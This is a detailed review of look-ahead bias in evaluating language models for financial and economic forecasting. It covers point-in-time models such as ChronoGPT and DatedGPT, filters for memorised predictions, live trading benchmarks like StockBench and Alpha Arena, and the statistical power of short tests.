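A point-in-time model's training data contains no later outcomes. The model is a real version of the imaginary model θₜ, which is trained only on text up to date *t*, but it is much smaller than researchers would like.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, introduced a series called ChronoGPT. They trained the first model on text up to 1999, then continued its training with each later year's text up to 2024. A researcher who wants to test forecasts for 2008 can use the 2007 version. *DatedGPT* describes twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team sorted web pages by the date a crawler copied them. A page copied in 2015 may be much older, but it cannot contain anything written later.

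Later knowledge can still leak in at the next stage, when developers train a model that only continues text to answer questions, using example questions and answers. People or modern language models write most of these examples, so the examples can reflect later events. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), the ChronoGPT team used GPT-4.1 to screen public collections of examples and kept only those it rated, with full confidence, as possible before 2000, which left more than 425,000. The DatedGPT team wrote about 60,000 new examples for each year from that year's web pages. Each example could use only words from its source page, plus connecting words such as "and" or "because".

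Both teams checked whether the cutoffs held. He and colleagues gave each ChronoGPT version a list of three successive US presidents and asked for the next. The versions named the right president in 67 of 83 cases within their training period and in none after it. This check would catch only a large leak, because it tests one very famous fact and the models missed some presidents from within their training period. The DatedGPT team measured perplexity, or how improbable a text is under a model, on company headlines from 2013 to 2024. For the 2020 model, perplexity rose steadily for headlines after 2020, as it should if the names and events were absent from its training data. This check is stronger because it covers thousands of ordinary facts.

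With such models, a researcher can measure look-ahead bias instead of inferring it. The DatedGPT team had models rate 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. In one set-up, a model with a cutoff in the previous year rated each year's headlines. In the other, the 2024 model rated all of them. A rating one standard deviation better was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher in the first set-up and 33.0 higher in the second, so later knowledge made the forecasts look about a sixth better. The yearly Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on the ratings was 3.20 in the first set-up and 3.65 in the second.

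The DatedGPT team also subtracted the dated model's rating of each headline from the 2024 model's rating. When this difference was one standard deviation larger, the next day's return was 26.4 basis points higher. The 2024 model might just be better at interpreting headlines, but the models' average scores on general language tests varied little with the training cutoff, from 39.4 to 41.8, so its memory of the outcomes is the more likely explanation.

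### What a clean model costs

Point-in-time models are small because little old text exists and training is expensive. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters and took about 2,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia A100 chips, and a researcher needs a new model for every cutoff. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, the DatedGPT and ChronoGPT models scored about 25%, which is what guessing would give. Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, an ordinary model of similar size, had about 31 times as much training text as ChronoGPT. An automatic judge preferred ChronoGPT's answers to Qwen's at most 17% of the time.

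It is therefore hard to tell whether a clean model does worse because it lacks hindsight or because it is less able. In a trading test by He and colleagues on Dow Jones news from 2007 to mid-2023, ChronoGPT reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 and a conventional model reached 1.76. The researchers conclude that at least 54% of the predictability remains without hindsight, since 0.95 is 54% of 1.76. The other 46% combines look-ahead bias with the difference in ability, in unknown proportions.

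In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using only text from before each model's cutoff date. They found that increasing the models' size substantially reduced the gap to ordinary models, and that portfolios built with them performed nearly as well as portfolios from models trained on all years. Two of the four authors work at AQR, an investment firm, which would have a use for reliable backtests. But leading models are far larger than 4 billion parameters and would probably recall more.

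Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, tested point-in-time models that are said to be much larger, with more than 500 billion parameters in the largest case. These Pitinf models come from the company PiT-Inference and have a stated effective cutoff of January 2020. Each model managed a portfolio of five technology shares (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla) and could change it once a month. Benhenda chose two half-years in which buy-and-hold earned almost the same, 25.3% and 24.8%. The table shows how many percentage points each approach finished ahead of buy-and-hold.

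| Approach | April to September 2021 | July to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| Simple momentum rule | +8.0 | +5.8 |

The ordinary models lost most of their advantage in the later period, as they would if they had relied on memory of 2021. The evidence for the Pitinf models is weaker, because six monthly decisions on five shares leave much to luck and Benhenda reports no repeated runs. A momentum rule also did about as well as Pitinf-Large. FinDendro measured that DeepSeek 3.2's knowledge ended between July and September 2024, so the later period was not entirely new to that model. Benhenda calls the Pitinf models commercial and gives a personal email address but no employer, so readers cannot tell whether Benhenda has a financial interest in them. Before trusting the stated cutoff, a buyer could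 run the checks that the ChronoGPT and DatedGPT teams used.

Altering a large model's output takes less computation than retraining the model. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, Merchant and Levy do this with two small helper models, one trained further on the information to forget and the other on the information to keep. As the large model chooses each word, the helpers' outputs shift its probabilities away from the information to forget and towards the information to keep. Merchant and Levy report that this removes both exact wording and general knowledge. The method needs a new pair of helpers for each set of facts, and the non-identification problem still applies.

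### Filtering out suspect predictions

Another idea is to let an ordinary model make its predictions and discard those that seem to come from memory. Membership inference can be used to estimate, from a model's behaviour, whether a text was in its training data. A model usually assigns higher probabilities to the words of a text it was trained on, so unusually high probabilities suggest that the text was in the training data.

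Roy, Misra and colleagues built such a filter in *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026). Seven small models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, made predictions about the shares of 50 large US companies between January 2019 and June 2024. For each company and date, the filter scored how likely each model was to have memorised the period and kept only the predictions of the half with the lowest scores. A first version of the paper, in March 2026, reported a large gain in returns. After peer review, Roy and colleagues checked their calculations and withdrew that result.

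The original backtest deducted trading costs from the rival strategies but not from the researchers' own. It also treated trading dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of about 4.5. On 56.7% of company-dates, so many models had the maximum score that the filter removed none. The corrected backtest uses 277 dates.

| Strategy | Yearly Sharpe ratio after costs |
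|---|---|
| All seven models, no filter | 0.22 |
| Corrected filter | 0.37 |
| All models except the weakest one | 0.38 |
| Equal holdings of all 50 shares | 0.96 |

The filter's gain over the unfiltered group was statistically significant in one test (p = 0.016) but not in another (p = 0.114). Roy and colleagues estimate that a reliable answer would take about 862 trading days of data. Leaving out one poor model worked as well as the filter, but they could identify that model only by looking at the same data.

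The score itself did not measure memory. Roy and colleagues fixed a date and tested whether the scores could identify the models whose training data covered it. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a covered model ranks as more suspect than one that is not covered, so 0.5 is chance. The raw scores reached an AUC of up to 0.99. But some models assign higher probabilities than others to almost any text, and in this group those models also had later cutoffs, so the scores mostly reflected which model had produced them. After Roy and colleagues put each model's scores on a common scale, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54.

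Part of the original evidence was also circular. The combined score included the time between the date and the model's cutoff, and Roy and colleagues tested whether it could tell dates before the cutoff from dates after it. Any score that contains the cutoff passes that test perfectly. Lookahead propensity avoids this problem because it comes from asking the model about the outcome and uses the cutoff only as a check. It can show that a whole backtest contains bias, but the paper that introduced it does not use it to remove single predictions.

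Even an accurate filter would be hard to judge by backtest returns, because many predictions from memory are correct and removing them should lower the return. A better criterion would be whether the model's filtered score on old data matches its score on data from after its training cutoff.

### Question sets that age

A dated question set becomes less useful as developers release new models. One FrontierFinance request, for example, is to rank biotechnology companies with drug trials due to report in 2025. A model with a 2024 cutoff has to work from what analysts knew beforehand, but one with a 2026 cutoff may have read the trial results. Those results may affect its ranking even if it searches only documents from before the question's date. If the newer model scores higher, some of the improvement may come from hindsight.

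Using only questions from after each model's cutoff avoids this, but Zhu and colleagues note that the usable window shrinks with every release and that different models no longer have the same one. The table shows the effect for three invented models on a trading test that ends in November 2026.

| Knowledge cutoff | Months of later data | Standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
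| September 2024 | 26 | 0.7 |
| January 2026 | 10 | 1.1 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 2.0 |

A fair comparison of all three models could use only the last three months, and over a period that short a worthless strategy could easily show a Sharpe ratio of 2. There is the least evidence about the newest model, which investors probably care about most.

Test designers have several partial remedies. BIGFINANCEBENCH withholds most of its questions, but the filings and news that the answers depend on can still enter training data. FinDendro is easy to extend because statistical offices publish new figures every month, but a research request with expert grading criteria takes much more work to replace. Zhu and colleagues chose disguise partly because it lets every model be tested on the same window, whatever its training cutoff. Questions about reported facts stay useful longer than questions that call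 for judgement, since hindsight rarely changes the answer.

### Events that are not in the data

All these methods remove knowledge of outcomes, but none of them adds events to test on. The ten short windows in Zhu and colleagues' test ranged from a rise of 24.3% to a fall of 6.5%, so none of them shows how a model would trade in a crash.

Point-in-time models make some old crises usable again. A researcher could test early versions of ChronoGPT on the fall in technology shares after 2000, the 2008 crisis and the 2020 crash without hindsight. Even if they passed all three, a failure rate of up to 63% per crisis would still be plausible by the formula for clean records. ChronoGPT is also very small, and a leading model might behave quite differently.

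Testing a leading model on the same crises would require disguising the data, and disguise probably works worst for crises. Few periods contain daily falls as large as those of October 2008 or March 2020, so the prices alone may reveal the date. Scaling down the price changes to hide the date also makes the crisis milder.

Even if the data were perfectly disguised, a test would show only how a model handles the banks, rules and technology of the time. For example, a repaired test on data up to 2022 would not include a bank run as fast as the one at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

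## What do live tests show, and how long must they run?

A model cannot have memorised outcomes from after its training data end, so researchers can test it on them without disguising names or applying a filter. They can replay the later period to the model day by day, or run a live test and record its trades as the market moves.

### What each design rules out

| Possible fault | Post-cutoff window | Live test, simulated orders | Live test, real money |
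|---|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the outcomes | Ruled out if the cutoff date is right | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The data contain later corrections | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The researcher reports the best of many attempts | Possible | Possible unless every account is public | Possible unless every account is public |
| Orders go through at unrealistic prices | Possible | Possible | Ruled out for orders of that size |
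| Another team cannot repeat the test | Ruled out if the data are public | Possible | Possible |

Testing a model on data from after its training cutoff requires knowing the cutoff date, which some developers, such as DeepSeek, do not publish. The replayed data can also contain hindsight, for instance if a news site has updated an article since it first appeared. And researchers can replay the same period as often as they like, which makes data snooping easy.

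A live test prevents the first two problems. It prevents the third only if the researchers fix the settings in advance and publish the results of every account, since someone who starts 20 live accounts could otherwise report only the best one. Trading with real money also provides evidence about fees and the prices orders get, though a $10,000 account provides little evidence about how a large fund's orders would move the market.

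### Trading shares in 2025

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2, over a post-cutoff window of 82 trading days, from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Each model started with $100,000 in cash and traded the shares of 20 companies in the Dow Jones index. Every morning, it received prices, its recent trades and up to five news articles per company, then chose whether to raise, lower or keep each holding. The team ran every model three times and averaged the results. The baseline portfolio split its money equally among the 20 companies' shares on the first day and held them.

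Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that most models struggled to beat buy-and-hold, but eight of the 13 models in their results table did beat it. Buy-and-hold returned 0.4%, those eight returned between 1.1% and 2.5%, and the other five returned between −2.8% and 0.3%. All 13 also had a smaller maximum drawdown, at 11.2% to 14.9% against 15.2% for buy-and-hold. However, Chen and colleagues did not deduct trading costs, which would hurt a model that trades every day more than a baseline that trades once. The eight models' lead of 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points might disappear if those costs were included.

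The choice of companies affected the results more than the choice of model. When the team varied the number of companies, both models that they tested showed a similar pattern:

| Number of companies | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.6% | −5.7% |
| 10 | +3.2% | +2.5% |
| 20 | +1.9% | −0.4% |
| 30 | −0.5% | −0.9% |

The likeliest reason is that the shares themselves rose or fell, and both models owned them.

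Chen and colleagues also compared a falling market, from January to April 2025, with a rising one, from May to August. Every model trailed buy-and-hold in the falling market and beat it in the rising one, whereas the two systems in FINSABER trailed buy-and-hold in both kinds of market. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place in the falling market to first in the rising one, while Kimi-K2's rank changed little. GPT-OSS-120B's results also varied most between identical runs, so part of its jump may be noise.

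The models had smaller drawdowns between March and June but lower returns than buy-and-hold between January and April. A model can produce both results by selling during a fall and buying back too late, as Wang's six models did in 2020. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models live with simulated orders for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model divided its money every day among 15 American shares and cash. All 21 made money, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. A rising market is a more likely cause than skill, but the results table has no buy-and-hold return for comparison, so we can't separate the two. The returns also leave out trading costs.

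The same models placed bets on Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a US recession in 2025. Seventeen of the 21 lost money, and four lost more than half. GPT-4.1, which had the highest return on shares, lost 34%. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets. They also compared returns with each model's score on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The rank correlation was 0.05 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which with 21 models requires a correlation above about 0.43 or below about −0.43.

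To check whether the models were guessing, Yu and colleagues recalculated returns as if every trade had happened some days late. Late trades lowered Polymarket returns by about 2%, but a two-day delay raised share returns very slightly. The timing of the share trades therefore added nothing measurable, although the team concludes that delays harm performance in general.

On 10 October, Amazon and Nvidia shares fell by more than 4% and every model in the test lost money. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already held a relatively large share of its portfolio in cash and had sold more shares before the fall, lost the least. But its caution held back its return over the whole 50 days, which was the second-lowest of the 21 models.

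In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) varied both the model and the software around it. From 1 August to 30 September 2025, they ran each of four agent designs on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. InvestorAgent is a single agent with a memory of its past trades. TradeAgent divides the work among roles found in a trading firm, HedgeFundAgent combines agents that imitate famous investors, and DeepFundAgent adjusts its positions using its trading history. Each day, the agents chose whether to buy, sell or hold shares in Tesla and the drug company BioMarin, as well as Bitcoin and Ethereum. A "sell" counted as a bet that the price would fall. The table gives each design's returns when its five models decided by majority vote.

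| | Buy-and-hold | InvestorAgent | TradeAgent | HedgeFundAgent | DeepFundAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | +29.1% | −0.4% | −29.2% | +8.6% |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | −5.5% | +1.2% | +23.7% | +9.5% |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | −2.2% | −7.3% | −9.1% | −0.5% |
| Ethereum | +18.6% | −2.0% | −9.9% | +39.7% | +4.9% |

Agents beat buy-and-hold in five of the 16 cases in the table, although Qian and colleagues conclude that agents do so consistently. Four of the five cases involve BioMarin, whose price fell, so holding cash was enough to beat buy-and-hold. No combination of agent design and model matched buy-and-hold on Tesla.

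They also conclude that an agent's design matters more than the model inside it, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that some designs leave the model little influence on returns. HedgeFundAgent's returns were identical to the hundredth of a percentage point with all five models. TradeAgent, however, lost 38.7% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Their table also converts each two-month return to a yearly one. Buy-and-hold on Tesla comes out at 962% a year, which is not a credible forecast, and a yearly figure based on an agent's two-month gain is no more reliable.

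### Trading options through a volatile year

*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models over a longer period. Despite its name, its published results come from a replay of all of 2025. The team chose that year because its sudden changes and volatile periods would test the agents' robustness, and because recent data limit memorisation. The second reason applies only to models whose knowledge cutoff precedes 2025. The eight include newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and if a model's training data extend into 2025, part of its test is only pseudo out-of-sample.

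In one task, the models held shares and could buy put options to limit losses. In another, they sold call options on their shares. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a set price, so the seller earns a fee but gives up any gain above that price. Luo and colleagues compared each model's results with those of the same portfolio without options, across five assets.

All eight models earned 3.1 to 13.7 percentage points less than buy-and-hold when they bought protection, and seven earned less than buy-and-hold when they sold calls. Buying protection reduced maximum drawdown for seven of the eight. GPT-5.6 Terra reduced it most, by 9.2 points, but also gave up the most return. The protection made gains when markets fell in February and March, but the models kept buying it after markets had stabilised and lost those gains.

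Insurance normally costs money, so a lower return alone does not show that the models traded badly. A fixed rule that traded the same kind of option throughout is a fairer comparison. When buying protection, the rule cost about the same as the models and reduced drawdown by about twice as much. When selling calls, the models beat the rule by 17.5 points.

The models also bet on how share prices would react to company results, in 90 to 96 cases each, and traded options that expire the same day, in 102 sessions each. Every model's median result was a loss in both tasks. When Luo and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of models, only GPT-5.6 Terra and MiniMax-M3 differed significantly on company results, and no pair did on same-day options. Three models had small average gains on same-day options, but these disappeared when the team raised the assumed gap between expected and obtained prices from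 $0.0001 to a more realistic $0.005.

Even if some of the models remembered parts of 2025, they did not profit reliably, so the negative result is easier to trust than a positive one from the same replay would have been.

### Trading with real money

The AI company Nof1 ran the best-known test with real money, Alpha Arena. In the first season, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies on the exchange Hyperliquid. These contracts let a trader bet on a price rising or falling with borrowed money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the models received prices, trading volumes and technical indicators every two or three minutes, but no news.

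According to the Chinese news site Sina's article *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), one season of Alpha Arena, a live trading test of AI models, lasted 17 days, from 18 October to 4 November 2025. Only two models made money.

| Model | Return reported by Sina |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
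| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

Other accounts agree on the two winners but not on the size of the losses. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also puts GPT-5's loss at 63%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, citing Nof1's founder, gives final balances of $4,126 for GPT-5 and $5,799 for Claude, losses of 59% and 42%. ForkLog dates the end to 3 November. The models traded with so much borrowed money that balances read a few hours apart could differ noticeably.

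A trade that Nof1 describes in detail shows how large the borrowing was. Early on 20 October, Claude's account held $12,296, a gain of 23% in about two days. Its three positions were worth $91,219, or 7.4 times the account, close to the range of 7 to 12 times in Elm Wealth's experiment. A fall of about 13.5% in all three coins would have wiped out the account, although Claude had set orders to sell automatically before that point. Two weeks later, Claude had lost about a third of its starting money.

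Nof1 acknowledged that the season was short, that the samples were small and that the prompt may have favoured some models. In its trial runs, apparently trivial changes to the prompt altered the models' trading considerably. Sina notes that the season also had no buy-and-hold baseline.

A second contest, called Season 1.5, ran from 20 November to early December 2025 and corrected some of these faults. Eight models traded tokens that follow the prices of large American technology shares and the Nasdaq index. Each model ran four $10,000 accounts under different rules. One account had no extra restrictions, another had strict loss limits, a third showed the model its rivals' rankings, and the last allowed maximum borrowing. Six of the 32 accounts made money, but the 32 together lost about a third of their combined $320,000.

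Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the account that showed the rankings and 12.1% across all four accounts. It made 158 trades in that account, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Qwen had made only 43 trades in the whole first season, so its trading habits in one contest were a poor guide to its habits in the next.

Later evidence is more limited. Sina reports that Nof1's Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. It also reports that Flat Circle, which tracks 11 live contests of this kind, found a positive median return in only two. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) has tested agents from ten model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, on live currency markets. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* lists Qwen, Kimi and Seed as the strongest after six weeks, and HKU reports a 9.9% return for Qwen. Qwen models have come first in two live contests, but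 the contests tested different versions and Qwen did not win Season 1.5.

### How long a test must run

Suppose that a strategy earns an average of *m* a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of *s*. Its true Sharpe ratio is *m*/*s*. After *T* years, the standard error of the measured average is *s*/√*T*, so the expected t-value, the average divided by its standard error, is

t = m / (s/√T) = Sharpe ratio × √T

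Researchers usually require a t-value above 1.96 before concluding that a result is not luck. A year has about 252 trading days, so 50 trading days are 0.198 years. For a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good by most investors' standards, the expected t-value after 50 trading days is √0.198, or 0.45.

The expected t-value reaches 1.96 after 1.96² = 3.84 years. Even then, the strategy would miss the threshold about half the time, because the measured t-value is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), which requires an expected t-value of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 and therefore a test of 2.80² = 7.84 years.

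| True Sharpe ratio | Expected t-value after 50 days | Years until it reaches 1.96 | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 15.4 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

In a 50-day test, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would pass the threshold about 6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a worthless strategy. It would also earn less than the risk-free rate in about a third of such tests. The result should therefore barely change anyone's opinion of the strategy.

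GPT-4.1 had the best Sharpe ratio on shares of the 21 models in LiveTradeBench, at 2.64. Multiplying this by 0.445 to adjust for the 50-day test gives a t-value of 1.18, well short of 1.96. By the formula behind the deflated Sharpe ratio, the best of 21 independent strategies with no skill would be expected to reach about 4.3 in 50 days. The right benchmark is lower because the models owned many of the same shares and so were not independent, but the observed ratio still gives no sign of skill.

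These figures are optimistic in one respect, because the Sharpe ratio compares a strategy with cash, while an investor wants to know whether it beats an index fund. The information ratio measures this by dividing the strategy's average lead over the index by the standard deviation of that lead. A strategy that beats the index by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has an information ratio of 0.5. Detecting that lead with 80% power takes about 31 years.

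Recording an account's value more often does not shorten the test needed to estimate its average growth. Average growth over a period depends only on the value at the start and at the end, so even recording it every minute makes the estimate no more precise. Alpha Arena's models received new data hundreds of times a day, but this did not make the growth estimates from its 17 days of results any more precise.

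An eight-year test is impractical when developers replace models within months. A test with 80% power that began with GPT-5 in 2025 would end in 2033, but LiveOption, published in 2026, already used GPT-5.6. A strategy's true Sharpe ratio is also unlikely to stay constant for that long, because competitors copy successful strategies and market conditions change.

Short tests are much better at exposing bad behaviour than at proving skill. The record of trades shows how much money a model borrowed and how often it traded, so positions worth 7.4 times the account are recognisably dangerous without a t-value. Tests also detect very poor strategies sooner than good ones, since a true Sharpe ratio of −3 takes less than a year to detect.

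### A window that nobody can rerun

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaForgeBench*, object that live results are not reproducible. Another team cannot trade through October 2025 again, and even if it could, the same model might trade differently. They gave models identical market data several times and got very different trades and returns, even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next word instead of drawing one at random. Models also often bought a share right after selling it, or sold one right after buying it, and instructions to hold for a minimum period did not fully stop this.

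They give three causes. A model has no lasting memory of its earlier trades, so it judges the market from scratch at each step. It must also turn smoothly changing prices into a choice to buy, hold or sell, so a tiny change in an indicator can reverse its decision. And it labels the current situation instead of planning for the long-term return after costs.

These causes explain erratic trading within a run better than they explain differences between runs. If the computation were exactly the same each time, a model without memory would give the same answer to the same input. Small numerical differences in how a provider's servers process a request are a plausible source of the differences between runs, and trading magnifies them. If one run buys Tesla on the second day and another does not, their accounts differ on the third day, so the model receives different input in each run.

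How much this matters varies by model. Across StockBench's three runs, the standard deviation of returns was about 0.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Running a model several times and averaging reduces this noise, but not the luck of the period itself:

variance of the average = variance from the market + (variance between runs) / (number of runs)

If a portfolio's returns have a standard deviation of 10% a year, which is typical of the share portfolios in LiveTradeBench, market movements create about 5.7 points of uncertainty over 82 days. GPT-OSS-120B's returns also vary by 3.2 points between runs. Together, these give a total uncertainty of 6.5 points for one run and 6.0 for the average of three. More runs cannot reduce it below 5.7.

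Zhang and colleagues propose that models should write trading strategies as computer code instead of placing trades. A program makes the same trades every time on the same data, so anyone can check the result. Their test has 633 requests drawn from real strategies and 270 that the team generated at three levels of difficulty. The easiest requests state every rule, and the model only has to write the code. Those at the middle level leave out important details, and the hardest give only an investment goal.

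This solves the reproducibility problem but changes what is being tested. The easiest level mostly tests programming, and a model that writes a good strategy may still trade badly by itself. The scores also come from running the code on past prices of seven assets, so memorization is a concern again. A model that has memorized which assets rose sharply can write a rule that buys and holds them, without mentioning any date.

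If the organisers of a live test save every input, another team can later replay the period as a post-cutoff window. Chen and colleagues have published StockBench's code, and Nof1 has archived the prompts and trades of Season 1.5. But a replay cannot reproduce real orders, and it becomes less useful as newer models appear. The training data of many current models probably cover StockBench's window in early 2025, which is why Chen and colleagues intend to keep moving it forward.

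### More models, more assets, more questions

Researchers who cannot wait eight years can try to collect more evidence in the same time. Testing many models is the easiest way, but models that hold similar shares win and lose together. If the results of *N* models all have a correlation of *r* with one another, they carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent results. With 21 models and a correlation of 0.8, that is 21/17, or about 1.2. Averaging over them removes the quirks of single models but hardly any of the market's luck.

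Adding assets to a live test helps more when their outcomes are less related. In LiveOption, GPT-5.6 Terra's average gain on company results was 0.40% per case, with a 95% interval from −1.10% to 1.95%, which implies a standard deviation of about 7.6 points per case. If the true average gain were 0.40%, detecting it with 80% power would take (2.80 × 7.6 / 0.40)², or about 2,800, independent cases. The model had 96. About 500 companies reporting four times a year would supply 2,000 cases annually, so a year and a half would be enough if the cases were independent. But companies report in the same few weeks and respond to the same economic news, so the test would need more than 2,800 cases.

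A live test can gather cases faster from forecasting questions than from trades. In *FINDEEPFORECAST*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) released new questions every Thursday for ten weeks from 27 October 2025, with forecasts due by Sunday. They collected 1,394 questions about eight economies and 1,314 companies. Of these, 1,019 asked for a scheduled figure, such as a company's earnings per share, and 375 asked whether an event would happen, such as a change of chief executive. The 13 systems tested included ordinary models with and without web search, and "deep research" agents, which plan and carry out long searches.

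| System | All questions | Scheduled figures | Yes-or-no events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 39.5% | 25.2% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 36.0% | 19.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 without search | 25.0% | 6.0% | 67.5% |

With 1,394 questions, the standard error of a score near 40% is about 1.3 points. The 11-point gap between GPT-5 with and without search is therefore far too large to be due to chance, in a test that ran as long as LiveTradeBench's 50 trading days. The 3.5-point gap between o3-deep-research and GPT-5 with search is less certain. The calculation treats the questions as independent, but questions about hundreds of companies reporting in the same quarter are not independent.

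The 79% score on events is hard to interpret without knowing how often the answer was "no". If 75% of the events did not happen, a system that always answered "no" would score 75%. On scheduled figures, a forecast of most economic indicators counts as correct only if it is within 1% of the actual value, so if inflation is 3.0%, a forecast of 3.1% is wrong. The margin is 5% for company figures in the millions, such as revenue.

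Accuracy also rose over the ten weeks, but Li and colleagues attribute this to a change in the mix of questions. As companies finished reporting their results, fewer of the difficult numerical questions remained. Someone who saw only the weekly totals might have concluded that the systems were improving.

Accurate forecasts do not guarantee profitable trades, because a share price already reflects what other investors expect. Trading on a correct forecast of a 10% rise in earnings gains nothing if everyone else forecasts the same. Ten weeks of questions cover only one set of economic conditions, however many companies they include. If interest rates and growth were stable throughout, 1,394 answers would not show how the systems would forecast after a sudden change.

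## How well do models forecast the economy in real time?

Official economic figures suit live tests because statistical offices publish them on fixed dates. Researchers can compare a model's forecasts with those central banks and economists make before each release. Two 2026 studies did this for the United States, and their results seem to conflict. One found ChatGPT's inflation forecasts much worse than a central bank's, while the other found that the best of four agents matched professional economists. Earlier studies relied mainly on past data, and most reported favourable results for the models.

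### Early results on past data

Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, tested PaLM, a model Google has since replaced. In June 2023 they told it to assume a past date, use only information available then, and forecast US inflation for that quarter and the next four. They averaged 509 answers for each forecast and compared the results with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. The table gives mean squared errors, in which a forecast 2 points off counts as 4.

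| Forecasts made in | Professional forecasters | PaLM, average answer | PaLM, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 2020 | 3.94 | 2.95 | 4.83 |
| 2021 | 14.97 | 7.21 | 15.77 |
| 2022 | 2.85 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 2023 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| All | 5.70 | 3.02 | 5.80 |

PaLM's average inflation forecast had about half the error of the professionals' forecasts. The professionals expected inflation to return quickly to 2%, whereas PaLM predicted it would stay high, which was the better forecast in 2021. But this result depended on averaging many random answers, and PaLM's overall advantage disappeared at temperature 0, which removes the randomness. Some of the random answers may have drawn on the actual outcomes, though averaging many guesses often improves a forecast even when none of them do.

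The 2023 row suggests that remembering past inflation helped PaLM forecast it. The row is based on a single inflation figure, because the data ended in the first quarter of that year. PaLM's forecast for that quarter was off by about 1.7 points, compared with 0.14 for the professionals. When Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici asked PaLM to report past inflation, it came close for every quarter except that one.

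Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici described their forecasts as in-sample but thought that PaLM could set later knowledge aside. For example, when told to pretend that it was January 2020, PaLM answered that Queen Elizabeth II was alive. A death as famous as hers is probably easier to exclude than an inflation figure. Eliseev and Seleznev later found that instructions to ignore later data fail for economic forecasts.

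Other researchers asked models to play economists. *LLMs as professional forecasters* (2025) gave simulated forecasters the economic data available at each date and found that they were often more accurate than human forecasters at medium and long horizons. *Prompting for Policy* (2025), by Iadisernia and Camassa, compared GPT-4o with the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters over 50 rounds, only six of which came after the model's training cutoff. Stevanović argues that memory does not affect comparisons between such roles if it shifts every role's forecast by the same amount. But the shift may differ between roles if one, such as an economist who remembers the 1970s, prompts the model to recall high inflation more often than another.

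According to *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025), a 2024 study found that language models adapted to numerical economic series did no better than established statistical methods.

### GPT-4 Turbo's inflation forecasts

Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) tested the same model in real time and on past dates in *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model announced in November 2023, to forecast US inflation for the current month and the next twelve. The model had no web access. In October 2025 they gave it the same request for past dates from January 2019 to April 2024, telling it to use only information available at the time.

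Alam and colleagues averaged each month's nowcasts and compared the averages with nowcasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, whose statistical model uses daily oil prices, weekly gasoline prices and past inflation. OpenAI has given both April and December 2023 as GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge cutoff, and the researchers used April.

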